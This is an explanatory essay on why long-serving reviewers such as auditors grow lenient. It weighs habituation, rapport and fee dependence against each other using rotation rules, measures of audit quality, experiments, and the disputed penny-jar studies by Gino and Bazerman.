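# Habituation and economic dependence as causes of weakened scrutiny by long-serving reviewers

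## What is the familiarity threat, and why is its cause disputed?

The familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close relationship makes a reviewer too accepting of the reviewed party's work or interests. The term comes from the ethics codes of accountants, who often audit the same company year after year. The same concern applies to anyone who repeatedly examines one organisation, such as a factory inspector, a bank supervisor or an outside group that tests AI systems for their developers.

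Most people accept that long service can weaken a reviewer's scrutiny, but they disagree about why. A reviewer may stop noticing things after seeing them many times, may come to like and trust the people under review, or may need their money. The cause matters because a rule that addresses one of these may not address the others. Company auditing is a good place to start because it has detailed rules on long relationships and decades of records.

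### How a company audit works

A company that sells shares to the public must publish yearly accounts showing what it owns, what it owes and what it earned. Its managers prepare those accounts and have reasons to make the company look better than it is. The law therefore requires an outside accountant, the auditor, to test a selection of the underlying evidence and publish an opinion on whether the accounts present the company fairly. Investors, lenders and suppliers, most of whom never meet the auditor, rely on that opinion.

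Large companies buy their audits from firms, many of which also sell tax advice and consulting. A firm's partners are its senior members, who typically own it and share its profits. For each client, one partner, called the lead or engagement partner, runs the audit with a team of employees. Audit partner tenure is the number of consecutive years the same partner has led a client's audit, and audit firm tenure is the number of consecutive years the firm has held the client. A firm in its fortieth year with a client may therefore have a lead partner who is only in her second year.

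The company under audit pays the auditor's fee. The European Commission's *Annexes to SEC(2011)1384* (2011), the impact assessment for its reform of the audit market, states that the finance director or chief executive often chooses the auditor in practice, and that shareholders at best ratify the choice. *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) was meant to move the choice away from management. The board's audit committee now runs a tender and recommends at least two candidates, and the shareholders' meeting votes on a proposal, but the company still pays the fee.

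Companies tend to keep the same auditor for a long time. A British report cited by the European Commission put the average at about 48 years among the hundred largest listed companies in London. Barclays had kept PwC or its predecessors since 1896. Two thirds of the companies in Germany's DAX 30 index had not changed auditor in 20 years, and about one in ten of the thousand largest American companies had kept the same firm for 50 years or more. These figures predate the 2014 regulation, which has since forced many European companies to switch.

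Part of the explanation is that a large company has few alternatives. Four networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) held more than 85% of the market for large listed companies in most EU countries, and one or two of them may already sell the company other services that conflict with an audit. Some contracts also required a company to use one of the four, which the regulation has since banned. Switching has another drawback, because a new auditor has to learn the business. According to the University of Kentucky's summary of a 2015 study by Timothy Bell, Monika Causholli and Robert Knechel, first-year audits took more hours and were more likely to get a low quality rating.

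When an auditor examines a figure that is wrong, outsiders benefit only if she finds the problem (detection) and then discloses it or insists on its correction (reporting). Reporting usually begins in private, when she asks management to change the number (a proposed adjustment). Nwaeze (2024), in *Auditors’ Life Cycle in Clients and Auditor Independence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, notes that disagreements over such adjustments are frequent and often end without a change of auditor.

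If management refuses and the error is large enough to matter, she can issue a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for a stated matter, or an adverse opinion, meaning that they are not fair. She can also decline to give an opinion. In Europe she must promptly tell the authorities about any of these outcomes, about a material breach of the rules that govern the company's business, and about serious doubt over its survival. She can also resign. If she insists, she knows that the client can replace her firm. The European Commission pointed to research in which companies that received a qualified opinion changed auditors more often than companies that received a clean one.

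### What the ethics codes define

The accounting profession's international code defines the familiarity threat as the threat that, because of a long or close relationship with a client or employer, an accountant "will be too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work" (International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants [IESBA], 2025). The American code uses almost the same words. The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditor independence threats and malpractice claims* quotes them and says this is perhaps the independence threat that lawyers suing auditors raise most often.

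Both codes list a separate self-interest threat, which IESBA defines as the threat that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence an accountant's judgment or behaviour.

The definition of the self-interest threat identifies a motive, while the definition of the familiarity threat gives only a circumstance (a long or close relationship) and an outcome (too much sympathy or acceptance), without explaining how one leads to the other. Length and closeness are also different things. An auditor can spend 15 years on a client whose managers she barely knows, or become friends with a finance director in 18 months.

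A long engagement therefore falls under both headings. Twenty years with a client means a long relationship and twenty years of fees, with the prospect of more. IESBA allows for this by stating that one circumstance might create more than one threat. An accountant filling in an independence checklist can tick both boxes, but someone designing a remedy needs to identify the cause, because the remedy has to act on it.

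Guidance written under the codes is sometimes based on one particular cause. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, has advised on senior audit staff who stay with a client for many years. In one of its examples, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, the threat arose from an increasingly close relationship with one of the client's senior managers, and that manager's departure could reduce or eliminate it. This makes sense if the cause is a personal tie, but much less sense if the auditor has grown used to the client's accounts, because those remain after the manager leaves.

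The international code does not clearly cover attention that fades with repetition. IESBA lists biases for accountants to watch for, and some are similar. In anchoring, a person uses an initial piece of information as a yardstick for everything later, and in selective perception, expectations influence what a person sees. But the list is separate from the five categories of threat, and no bias on it describes a reviewer who responds less to a warning sign because she has seen it before.

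### Three causes in the same audit

An invented case shows how the candidate causes differ. A machinery maker sells on credit and has €100 million in unpaid customer bills. Each year it sets aside a reserve for the bills that customers will never pay. Over nine years the reserve falls from 6% of unpaid bills to 3%, by a third of a percentage point a year, although customers pay no more reliably than before. The reserve is now €3 million too small, and the company has overstated its profit by a total of €3 million over the nine years. The same partner has led the audit throughout, and she signs a clean opinion.

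One possible cause is habituation, a weaker response to the same or slowly changing signs after repeated exposure, including a shift in what the reviewer considers normal. The partner compares this year's reserve with last year's and finds a tiny change, as she did the year before. She sincerely sees no problem, so she has nothing to report.

The cause may instead be rapport, meaning liking, trust or identification between a reviewer and the people reviewed. In this case, the partner does notice that 3% looks low, but the finance director tells her that the big customers have promised to pay. She has dealt with him for all nine years and he has always been honest with her, so she accepts this without asking for the letters and bank records she would demand from a stranger. She might do the same even if a government agency paid her salary.

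Economic dependence is a reviewer's stake in keeping the relationship. When this is the cause, the partner notices the thin reserve and does not believe the explanation, but she lets it go because pressing for a €3 million correction could send the client and its fees to a rival and perhaps hurt her chances of promotion. She would do the same even if the finance director had started last month. The stake can be large because an incumbent's yearly fee may exceed the cost it would avoid by dropping the client. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. Partners can also have a personal stake. The European Commission quoted German inspectors who found, in individual cases, that big firms' systems for appointing and paying partners put winning business ahead of audit quality.

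Outsiders see the same clean opinion on accounts with too small a reserve in every version. The causes can also reinforce each other, since a partner who wants to keep the client has a reason to find the finance director convincing.

The profession has mostly debated two of these. The University of Kentucky describes the longstanding concerns as "social bonding", becoming friendly and overly trusting, and "economic bonding", depending financially on a particular client. Habituation gets less attention, though something close to it is central to Nwaeze's account. He describes an audit team that is strict while under scrutiny at the start, eases off once the scrutiny fades, and grows bored and starts ticking boxes after repeating the same work many times. He attributes the late-stage problem to disengagement rather than wilful bias.

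Nwaeze's evidence is a count of auditors who left after a dispute with the client. About 65% of the resignations and 60% of the dismissals fell in the first six years of the relationship, and fewer than 10% of such changes came after year 15. Growing boredom could produce this pattern, but so could growing friendship or growing dependence on the fee. The pattern could appear even if no auditor became more lenient over time, since pairs that cannot agree tend to part early and leave the compatible ones. Nwaeze's statistical model adjusts for factors commonly linked to auditor changes, but it does not show which process is at work.

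### Why Europe and the United States chose different rules

Lawmakers had to set rules without settling the question, and their rules differ. The United States requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years but sets no limit for the firm, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). The European Union limits both. Key partners must leave after seven years and stay away for three, while the firm must leave after ten and stay away for four. A member state may extend the firm's term to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit jointly.

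Singapore Management University lists the usual arguments for changing only the partner: a newcomer has a fresh perspective and is more likely to detect problems, the outgoing partner tidies up in the final year for fear of what a successor might tell colleagues, and a newcomer has no close tie to management. These arguments address habituation and rapport, and add some pressure from peers, but the firm still earns its income from the client. If the fee is what softens audits, the American rule does little to fix the problem. Researchers including Gipper, Hail and Leuz have studied how a partner's tenure affects audit quality.

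The European Commission made the fee argument explicitly in *Reforming the Audit Market* (2011), a set of questions and answers published with its original proposal. It called partner rotation an important improvement but said it did not go far enough, because firms still cared most about "client retention". It argued that a new partner would feel pressure to keep a long-standing client and would be reluctant to criticise a colleague's earlier work. The Commission wanted companies to change audit firms after six years. When the European Parliament voted for a ten-year limit, the Commission's *Reform of the EU Statutory Audit Market* (2014) repeated the point about client retention but omitted the one about colleagues.

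Nwaeze quotes the 2014 wording as if it came from the regulation itself, but it comes from the European Commission's *Memo* (2014), an updated edition from June 2014 that he dates to 2011. The error matters because the Commission and the legislators gave different reasons for firm rotation. The Commission promoted it largely as a cure for economic dependence. In the regulation's recitals, where legislators explain their purposes, the European Union justifies the limit on firms as a way "to address the familiarity threat" and does not mention client retention. Dependence on fees has a separate recital and its own remedy. When one client supplies more than 15% of a firm's income for three years running, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, which then considers an extra quality review and, if the share stays that high, whether to keep the firm.

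The Commission's argument also has a gap. If partner rotation fails to restore scrutiny, the cause could be the firm's wish to keep the client, but it could also be the firm's habits. A new partner inherits last year's files, the same checklists and much of the same team, and Nwaeze argues that rotating one person is unlikely to disturb such routines. A third possible cause is reluctance to contradict a colleague. IESBA classes this as a self-review threat, the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment made by someone in the same firm. Replacing the whole firm removes the old routines, friendships and loyalties together, so even a clear improvement afterwards would not show which of them had weakened scrutiny. Economic dependence would also remain, because the client pays the new firm too and that firm will want to be reappointed.

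American regulators have taken the fee argument seriously too. According to Nwaeze, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States, suggested in 2011 that limiting a firm's years with a client would relieve the pressure that comes with an unbroken stream of fees and bring a fresh look. Two years later its chief auditor, Marty Baumann, asked whether a partner on a 50-year-old account worries about losing a "crown jewel" client. He said he did not know whether that was worse than the danger of a first-year auditor missing risks in a large, complex company. In 2017 the board settled for requiring audit reports to state the year in which the firm's unbroken service began.

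### How researchers measure audit quality

Baumann is uncertain largely because scrutiny is hard to measure. Nobody outside the audit can watch an auditor decide whether to challenge the client, so researchers rely on indirect evidence of that decision. The machinery maker's thin reserve is a useful test of how much each kind of evidence would reveal.

Restatements are the most concrete measure of audit quality. A company restates when it corrects accounts it has already published, which shows that the auditor either missed an error or allowed it. But the company can restate only if someone finds the error. If a habituated partner has stopped noticing the problem and nobody else looks, the partner's record will show no restatement. Restatements may even cluster after a change of auditor, because the new auditor finds the old mistakes.

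Researchers who want a number for every company and every year often use abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not arrived as cash:

accruals = reported profit − cash from operations

A company with €10 million of profit and €6 million of operating cash has €4 million of accruals. A statistical model predicts the normal accruals for that kind of business, typically from its sales growth and equipment. If the model predicts €3 million, the remaining €1 million counts as abnormal. This may mean that managers overstated profit and the auditor allowed it, but it may equally mean that the model fits this company badly. The shrinking reserve adds only about €0.3 million to profit in any one year, which could easily be smaller than the model's error. The measure is also calculated from the finished accounts, so it cannot distinguish an honest client from a strict auditor.

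A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published warning that a client may not survive the coming year. Researchers like to study these opinions because they are public and managers usually hate them. They only apply to companies in financial trouble, though, and the machinery maker is healthy. Nwaeze finds that 64% of first-time warnings come in the first three years of an auditor's tenure and only 8% after year 11. These percentages can mislead, because only some auditors stay with a client into a twelfth year. He reports a similar pattern from a regression.

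Proposed adjustments are the measure closest to the audit work itself. They record what the auditor found and asked management to change. If the files also show which requests she later dropped, they can help distinguish a failure to detect an error from a failure to report it. In the example, the file contains nothing about the reserve if the cause is habituation, but if the cause is economic dependence it might contain a €3 million request that she withdrew, unless she avoided writing it down. These records are normally in the firm's private papers, and a low number of proposed adjustments is ambiguous because a client may make fewer mistakes after years of correction.

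Some studies use expert reviews of the audit files instead. Bell, Causholli and Knechel used one international firm's internal quality ratings for 265 American audits. Public inspectors do similar work. In a report that the European Commission cited, Dutch inspectors found relevant weaknesses in 29 of 46 audits by the four largest firms. Reviewers can see whether the auditor asked for evidence about the reserve, but if she didn't, they can seldom tell why.

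## What evidence could tell the causes apart?

Auditing research usually combines the two steps of a review, detection and reporting, in a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. For her, audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count it among the two most cited definitions in the field. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, give her full wording, which makes this the probability as the market assesses it. Anyone studying causes needs the actual probability, which is a product of two terms:

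quality = d × r

Here d is the chance that the reviewer detects an existing problem, and r is the chance that she reports a problem she has detected.

Habituation should mainly lower d, and economic dependence should mainly lower r. Rapport is harder to place. The machinery maker's partner noticed that a 3% reserve looked low but then believed the finance director's explanation. If a problem counts as detected only once the reviewer concludes that something is wrong, rapport also lowers d, but only where the evidence is ambiguous enough for a friendly client's explanation to convince the reviewer.

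### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a company's accounts contain 100 problems. A new reviewer detects 80 of them and reports 72. The other rows show what the same reviewer might detect and report after eight years, depending on which cause has weakened their scrutiny.

| Reviewer | Detects | Reports | Misses | Detects but drops | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80 | 72 | 20 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
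| Habituated | 60 | 54 | 40 | 6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Dependent | 80 | 54 | 20 | 26 | 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.54 |
| Trusting (rapport) | 60 | 54 | 40 | 6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

Whether the cause is habituation or economic dependence, the reviewer reports 54 of the 100 problems in the accounts after eight years. A drop in her reporting rate from 0.72 to 0.54 would show that her scrutiny had weakened, but nobody could identify the cause from the outcome record alone.

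The remedy still depends on which cause is at work. Suppose a new rule made the habituated reviewer perfectly frank, so that r = 1. Quality would rise only to 0.60, since she cannot report what she has not seen. If training gave the dependent reviewer perfect detection, quality would rise only to 0.675, which is also below the fresh reviewer's 0.72. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* applies similar reasoning to companies' in-house auditors, arguing that competence and independence may each do little to improve the accounts without the other. Its survey of 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies measured the two separately.

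The audit file would help identify the dependent reviewer. She has dropped 26 problems that she knew about, compared with 6 for the habituated reviewer, and some of those may have left a trace in the file. The habituated and trusting reviewers have identical counts, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems are missing. The habituated reviewer should miss familiar or slowly changing signs, even when the file contains the proof. The trusting reviewer should catch those signs but miss problems that management can plausibly explain away, including new ones.

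All of this assumes that somebody knows there were 100 problems, which is rarely true of real audits. Caster, Massey and Wright observe in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that earlier studies assumed the errors auditors detected accurately reflected all significant errors. Habituated auditors undermine that assumption because the errors they miss never enter the data.

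The number of problems can also change while the reviewer is in place. If the client improves until its accounts contain only 61 problems, a reviewer with a quality of 0.54 leaves about 28 uncorrected, the same number that a fresh reviewer leaves when there are 100. *A review of archival auditing research* describes audit quality as "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the company's own reporting. Researchers can separate the reviewer's quality from the number of problems by planting known errors in a test file, or by having a second, independent reviewer examine the same material.

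### Where the split breaks down

Money can affect detection as well as reporting. DeAngelo argued that a large audit firm should deliver better audits because it has more to lose if a scandal drives away its other clients. Simunic and Stein objected that the link between this incentive and the chance of discovering a breach was "very vague".

One possible link is biased perception. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that people with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it and judge the evidence against it more harshly, usually without realising. A dependent partner might then sincerely judge the thin reserve to be adequate. Her file would contain no withdrawn request and would look much like a habituated partner's.

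Money can also affect how hard a reviewer looks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Auditor-Client Bonding and Audit Quality*, model an auditor who chooses a quality level q between 0 and 1. Her expected legal costs are l(1 − q), which fall as quality rises. Her effort costs are kq², so each further improvement costs more than the one before. Here l and k are positive constants that set the size of the two costs. Setting the derivative of the total, −l + 2kq, to zero gives the cheapest choice:

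q = l / 2k

With invented values of l = 8 and k = 5, the auditor chooses quality q = 0.8. If a tighter budget makes effort a third more burdensome, she chooses 0.6. The model mainly concerns a different pressure, in which an auditor who expects to gain from keeping a client next year accepts a lower q this year. Lower quality makes detection less likely in the model, so either pressure leaves more problems undiscovered. For example, a partner who never asks for the bank records has no findings from them to suppress. Time sheets could reveal a cut in hours, but a bored reviewer may also cut her hours.

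Moore and colleagues suggest another explanation for gradual drift. An auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year may feel she has to justify that decision the next year, when the client pushes a little further. In their illustration, auditor and client are jointly hiding their past practices by the fourth year. This could look like habituation, but the pressure comes from having signed the earlier accounts. One check would be to show the machinery maker's nine years of reserves, in order, to a reviewer who signed none of them. She would have no past decision to defend, but habituation could still dull her response.

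### Comparisons that separate the causes

The causes can look alike in a single file, so better evidence comes from varying one while holding the others as steady as possible. The table lists six such comparisons and the result to expect if only one cause is at work.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | If habituation is the cause | If rapport is the cause | If dependence is the cause |
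|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partner, same firm | The lead partner's past exposure and personal ties | The client, the firm and its fee | Detection recovers, except where the firm's own routines are stale | Ambiguous cases get stricter readings | Reporting stays low, because the firm still wants the fee |
| New firm, same partner | The firm, its procedures and the partner's rewards | The partner's exposure and personal ties | Detection stays low | Ambiguous cases still get lenient readings | Reporting rises or falls with the partner's new stake |
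| Reviewer whom the reviewed party does not pay | The fee stake is absent | Long service and regular contact | Detection still falls over the years | Readings of ambiguous cases still soften as ties form | Reporting does not fall over the years |
| Different payer, same reviewer | Who pays the reviewer and can replace her | Her skill, exposure and personal ties | No change | No change | Reporting recovers |
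| Friendly contact without fees | Liking and trust | No fee stake and no long exposure | No difference | More leniency, mainly in ambiguous cases | No difference |
| Fees without contact | Whether pay or future work depends on pleasing the reviewed party | No personal tie and no long exposure | No difference | No difference | Fewer reports |

Real situations will probably be less tidy than the expected results. Partner rotation affects both habituation and rapport, so to separate them a researcher would have to check whether the new partner caught slow-moving problems, arguable ones or both.

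It is rarer for a client to change audit firms but keep the same partner. China is a good place to look for such cases because at least two named auditors sign each audit report there. Chen, Su and Wu (2011), in *Forced Audit Firm Change, Continued Partner‐Client Relationship, and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied Chinese companies forced to change audit firms. They compared companies that kept their former partner with those that got a different one, over the three years after the switch.

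However, the partner's stake may change in such a move. Chen and colleagues (2009) argue that a partner who brings clients along can win a promotion or a larger share of the new firm's profits. They therefore compare clients for whom both signing auditors moved with clients for whom only one did, expecting an auditor without the same stake to restrain the other. After the move, though, the auditor without that stake may also be new to the client, which also weakens habituation and rapport. The years before the move allow a cleaner comparison because both auditors still worked at the old firm.

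The same project had unusually direct data on the adjustments auditors make to clients' figures. Chinese audit firms licensed for the securities market must file these adjustments with the accountants' institute, which let the researchers use them.

Clients who follow a partner to a new firm may also already differ from those who don't. To try to account for this, *Client following former audit partners and audit quality* separates clients who followed by choice from those whose old firm had come under regulatory sanctions.

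For reviewers who are not paid by the organisation they review, such as government inspectors, it is useful to compare their early and later years with the same organisation. Comparing them with private auditors would mix the effect of the fee with differences in training and legal powers. Reviewers who receive no fee can still have a stake in the organisation. Moore and colleagues note that auditors often take jobs with their clients, and an inspector who hopes to work for the factory she inspects has a similar reason to be lenient.

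The two-year field experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to changing only who pays the reviewer. It studied environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where audited firms normally chose and paid their auditors. According to UChicago Urban Labs, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 industrial plants to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Independent checkers measured pollution with the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so their readings give an estimate of what an accurate report should have contained.

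However, the new system also assigned auditors to plants at random and monitored their accuracy at the same time as it began paying them from a common pool. Random assignment can break up old relationships, and monitoring can make auditors more careful. A difference between the two groups of plants would therefore reflect the combined effect of these changes, not the effect of payment alone.

Laboratory experiments can separate the causes better. *Prompting the Benefit of the Doubt* describes an experiment in which some participants playing auditors had a chance to form a modest, friendly bond with the person whose figures they checked. The experiment also varied whether the evidence left any doubt about the misstatement. If rapport works by making people read ambiguous evidence more leniently, the bond should matter more when there is doubt. If the bond also makes them less strict when there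 is no doubt, that would suggest people go easy on friends even when they know them to be wrong.

A friendly meeting can affect the manager as well as the auditor. Rimkus (2024), in *When is Bonding Worth the Risk*, points out that social bonding can improve how managers behave towards the auditor. A manager who becomes more forthcoming may make problems easier to detect, and one who becomes more honest may create fewer of them. Either change could hide the fact that the auditor has become more lenient. To isolate the auditor's judgement, an experimenter can set the manager's figures and answers in advance.

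A laboratory experiment can easily separate fees from contact by having participants review figures from a client they never meet and paying some of them more if the client is satisfied. It is harder to tell whether a lenient participant noticed a problem and kept quiet or had a biased view of the figures. The experimenter could ask each participant for a private estimate of the true figure, with a separate reward for accuracy, before asking for the official report. If the private estimate was accurate but the report was lenient, that would mean the participant saw the problem and withheld it. If the private estimate was already too generous, money probably influenced her judgement before she made the report.

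None of the six comparisons varies repeated exposure by itself, so they can support habituation only by ruling out the alternatives. *The Effects of Auditor Tenure and Predictability of The Client's Information Environment*, a conference paper, comes closer by examining tenure together with the predictability of a client's information. To isolate exposure, researchers could pay reviewers a flat rate to check a series of anonymous files, with no client to befriend or please. One group would see a figure worsen in small steps, while another would see it stay normal and then jump to the same final value. If the first group flagged the final figure less often, neither friendship nor fees could explain the difference.

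## Does repeated exposure lower a reviewer's guard?

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported that laboratory participants acting as watchdogs accepted inflated figures far more readily when the figures had risen in small steps than when they had risen suddenly. This would strongly support habituation, but Bazerman no longer stands by the paper.

### How an accepted figure becomes the new normal

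In the machinery maker's audit, the reserve falls each year by an amount small enough to pass as ordinary variation, and the partner uses the figure she accepts as her benchmark for the next year. The size of change that would worry her stays the same, but after one year she measures it from 5.67% rather than 6%.

Gino and Bazerman take their account of this process from the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who called it the induction mechanism. People judge new conduct against past conduct, so if last year's behaviour was acceptable, slightly different behaviour seems acceptable too. A related idea is routinisation, in which a practice comes to look ordinary through repetition. Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that the earlier writing on how misconduct becomes routine contained no empirical evidence that these processes exist.

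How far a figure can drift depends on how quickly the benchmark follows it. A simple rule captures this:

next benchmark = current benchmark + α × (this year's figure − current benchmark)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the partner compares each figure only with last year's, and at α = 0 she compares it only with the original 6%. Suppose she questions any gap of more than half a percentage point. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for a reserve that keeps falling.

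| Year | Reserve | Gap if α = 1 | Gap if α = 0.5 | Gap if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5.33% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5.00% | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.00% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.00 |

If her benchmark is fixed, she questions the reserve in the second year. If the benchmark moves halfway each year, she questions it in the third, and if she looks only at last year's figure, she never does. When the reserve falls by a steady δ each year, the gap settles at δ/α, because the benchmark then falls each year by as much as the reserve. A partner with this tolerance would therefore never question the decline if α is above two thirds. But if the reserve dropped from 6% to 3% in a single year, the gap would be three points and she would question it at once, whatever her α.

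The same rule can make a reviewer stricter. If a client's accounts improve year after year, her benchmark rises with them, and she may start to object to faults she once let through. Long exposure leads to leniency only if the accounts are getting worse, or if she was already used to bad ones.

Whether changing the partner helps also depends on where the benchmark is kept. A benchmark held only in the partner's memory is lost when she leaves, but the file she hands on also records last year's reserve. A new partner who treats the recorded 3.33% as the natural starting point is anchoring on a number she has seen once, yet she accepts 3% as easily as her long-serving predecessor would have. An experiment could separate anchoring from habituation by varying both whether auditors see the prior-year figure and whether they worked on the earlier audit. If the figure alone made them lenient, changing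 the partner would not help much.

### Economy of effort and fatigue

A reviewer who checks less after years of clean results may simply be spending her time sensibly. Suppose one client in five manipulates its accounts, and a thorough audit catches a manipulator with a probability of 30% in any given year. If honest clients never raise a false alarm, the chance that a client with five clean years is a manipulator is:

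(0.2 × 0.7⁵) / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 0.04

The risk has fallen from 20% to 4%, so the partner has good reason to move some hours to other clients. She would look hard again if a large customer went bankrupt, whereas a habituated partner might not react to the same warning.

The calculation assumes that each clean year was a real test. A partner who only compares the reserve with last year's has almost no chance of catching a slow decline, so she learns almost nothing about it from five clean years. If she still finds them reassuring, she may cut her testing elsewhere too, believing the cut is justified. Habituation and economy of effort can therefore reinforce each other.

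Fatigue follows a different pattern from habituation. A tired reviewer misses things late in the day or late in the busy season, with new clients as well as old ones, and recovers with rest. A habituated partner should still spot a thin reserve at a company she has never audited, but a holiday should not help her see the one at the machinery maker. The bored, box-ticking audit team in Nwaeze's account could be either tired or habituated.

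Comparing a gradual change with a sudden one helps to separate these explanations. Two groups that judge the same number of figures should be about equally tired by the end. Economy of effort predicts the opposite of habituation, because a reviewer who has seen a long run of accurate figures has more reason to trust the next one and should be more likely to let a sudden jump through.

### The penny-jar experiments

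Gino and Bazerman introduced their experiments with an imagined auditor whose firm has an excellent relationship with a large client and earns tens of millions of dollars a year from it. In one version, the client's accounts are sound for three years and break the law in the fourth. In the other, they are sound for one year and then get a little worse each year, reaching the same violations in year four. The fee and the relationship are the same in both versions, but the researchers expected the auditor to sign off more readily when the accounts worsened gradually.

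Study 1 had 76 participants, mostly students, half of them randomly assigned to a gradual change and half to a sudden one. For the first 16 rounds, they looked at photographs of a jar of pennies on a computer screen and estimated how much money it held. In the next 16 rounds, which supplied the results, they acted as approvers and accepted or rejected estimates that came with the pictures. To accept an estimate, an approver had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

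The jar held about $10 in each of those rounds. In the sudden-change group, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. In the gradual group, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups saw identical estimates from then on. The table shows the share of each group that accepted them.

| Round | Estimate shown | Accepted after a gradual rise | Accepted after a sudden jump |
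|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $14.02 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | $14.01 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | $13.98 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | $13.99 | 61% | 32% |
| 15 | $14.02 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | $14.03 | 61% | 37% |
| Average | | 52% | 24% |

Taken at face value, these numbers fit habituation better than fatigue or economy of effort. One result fits less well with the step-by-step account, in which a figure becomes the new benchmark once the reviewer has accepted it. In the gradual group, acceptance rose from 26% to 61% between rounds 11 and 12 although the estimate hardly changed, so at least a third of the group accepted a figure right after rejecting one almost identical to it. Merely seeing the earlier figure may have been enough to make it the benchmark. Acceptance also rose in the sudden-change group, and Gino and Bazerman suggested that those participants either adapted to the inflated estimates or began to doubt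 their own judgement.

Nobody can count the pennies in a photograph, so a participant might sensibly treat the estimates as information about how much money a jar held. The sudden-change group learned what $10 looks like from ten correct estimates, while the gradual group saw similar jars with rising estimates. An auditor is in a better position because she can ask for customers' payment records rather than rely on the client's figure.

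The payments also complicate the result. An approver earned 4% of every estimate she accepted and nothing for a rejection. The computer checked the estimate in one randomly chosen round out of ten, and she lost $5 if she had accepted one that was off by more than 10%. Even an approver who was certain that a $14 estimate was off by that much would earn 56 cents by accepting it and lose an average of 50 cents in penalties, a net gain of about 6 cents, assuming she kept her share when the check caught the error.

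Both groups faced the same payments from round 11 on, so money alone cannot explain why one accepted twice as often, but their earlier rounds differed. In the gradual series, the estimates were already more than 10% too high by round 4, so participants had seven rounds in which they could earn money by signing for inflated figures before the estimate reached $14. Some may have grown comfortable taking the money, or wanted to stay consistent with their earlier signatures, a pressure that Moore and colleagues describe in auditors. The sudden-change group had signed only for accurate estimates. Even a sound result from Study 1 would therefore not have separated habituation from the effects of money and past commitments.

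Study 2 came closer to separating what people perceived from what they were willing to accept. Another 74 people judged estimates for 12 rounds, then made their own for four more. They earned 8% of each of their own estimates that fell within 10% of the true amount. In rounds 11 and 12, the gradual group accepted 43% of the estimates and the sudden-change group accepted 12%. The gradual group's own estimates of the money in the jar then averaged $11.14, and the sudden-change group's averaged $10.23.

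The gradual group's view of the jar had apparently shifted, but by much less than its signatures implied. In round 12, 59% of the group signed a statement that they believed an estimate of $14 was within 10% of the truth, which is possible only if the jar holds at least $12.70 or so. In round 13, the group's own estimates averaged $11.38 with a standard deviation of $1.70. If they followed a bell curve, only about a fifth of participants put the jar at $12.70 or more. Many of the people who signed probably did not believe the figure, which suggests a failure of reporting as well as detection.

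Gino and Bazerman also recognised that the gradual group might have given high estimates because it expected to get away with them. They designed Study 3 partly to address such motives. It added a condition without a financial incentive, so the objection about the 4% payment applies to the first two studies but not to that condition. Study 3 also recorded how long each decision took and included a word-completion task meant to detect thoughts participants were unaware of. In the abstract, they report the gradual-change effect across all four studies and attribute at least part of it to a failure to notice.

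### The failed replication

Bazerman withdrew his support in a statement dated 25 February 2025. He posted it on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from. He had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study in this paper", and it did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them.

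The statement does not identify which of the four studies the team repeated, how many people took part or how large a difference they found. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the replication rules out a small effect, but it should still count heavily against an effect as large as the one in the paper. In Study 1, approvers in the gradual group accepted an average of 3.11 of the last six estimates, compared with 1.45 in the other group, a gap of about 0.86 standard deviations. If the true gap were that large, a repeat with the same number of people would find a statistically significant difference about 19 times in 20.

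The original data cannot easily settle the matter. According to the table on Many Co-Authors, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, while her co-author never had access to the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results. Bazerman has also withdrawn his support for a 2010 paper he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu on a different effect, the influence of chance outcomes on how people judge the ethics of a decision. Its replication also failed.

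Gino has faced accusations of fabricating data in other work. In 2021, Harvard Business School, where she was a professor, received allegations of research misconduct against her. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 4)*, completed a series on their blog Data Colada presenting what they called evidence of fraud in four of her papers. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data for those studies. Harvard's case concerns papers from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, so it does not include the 2009 paper.

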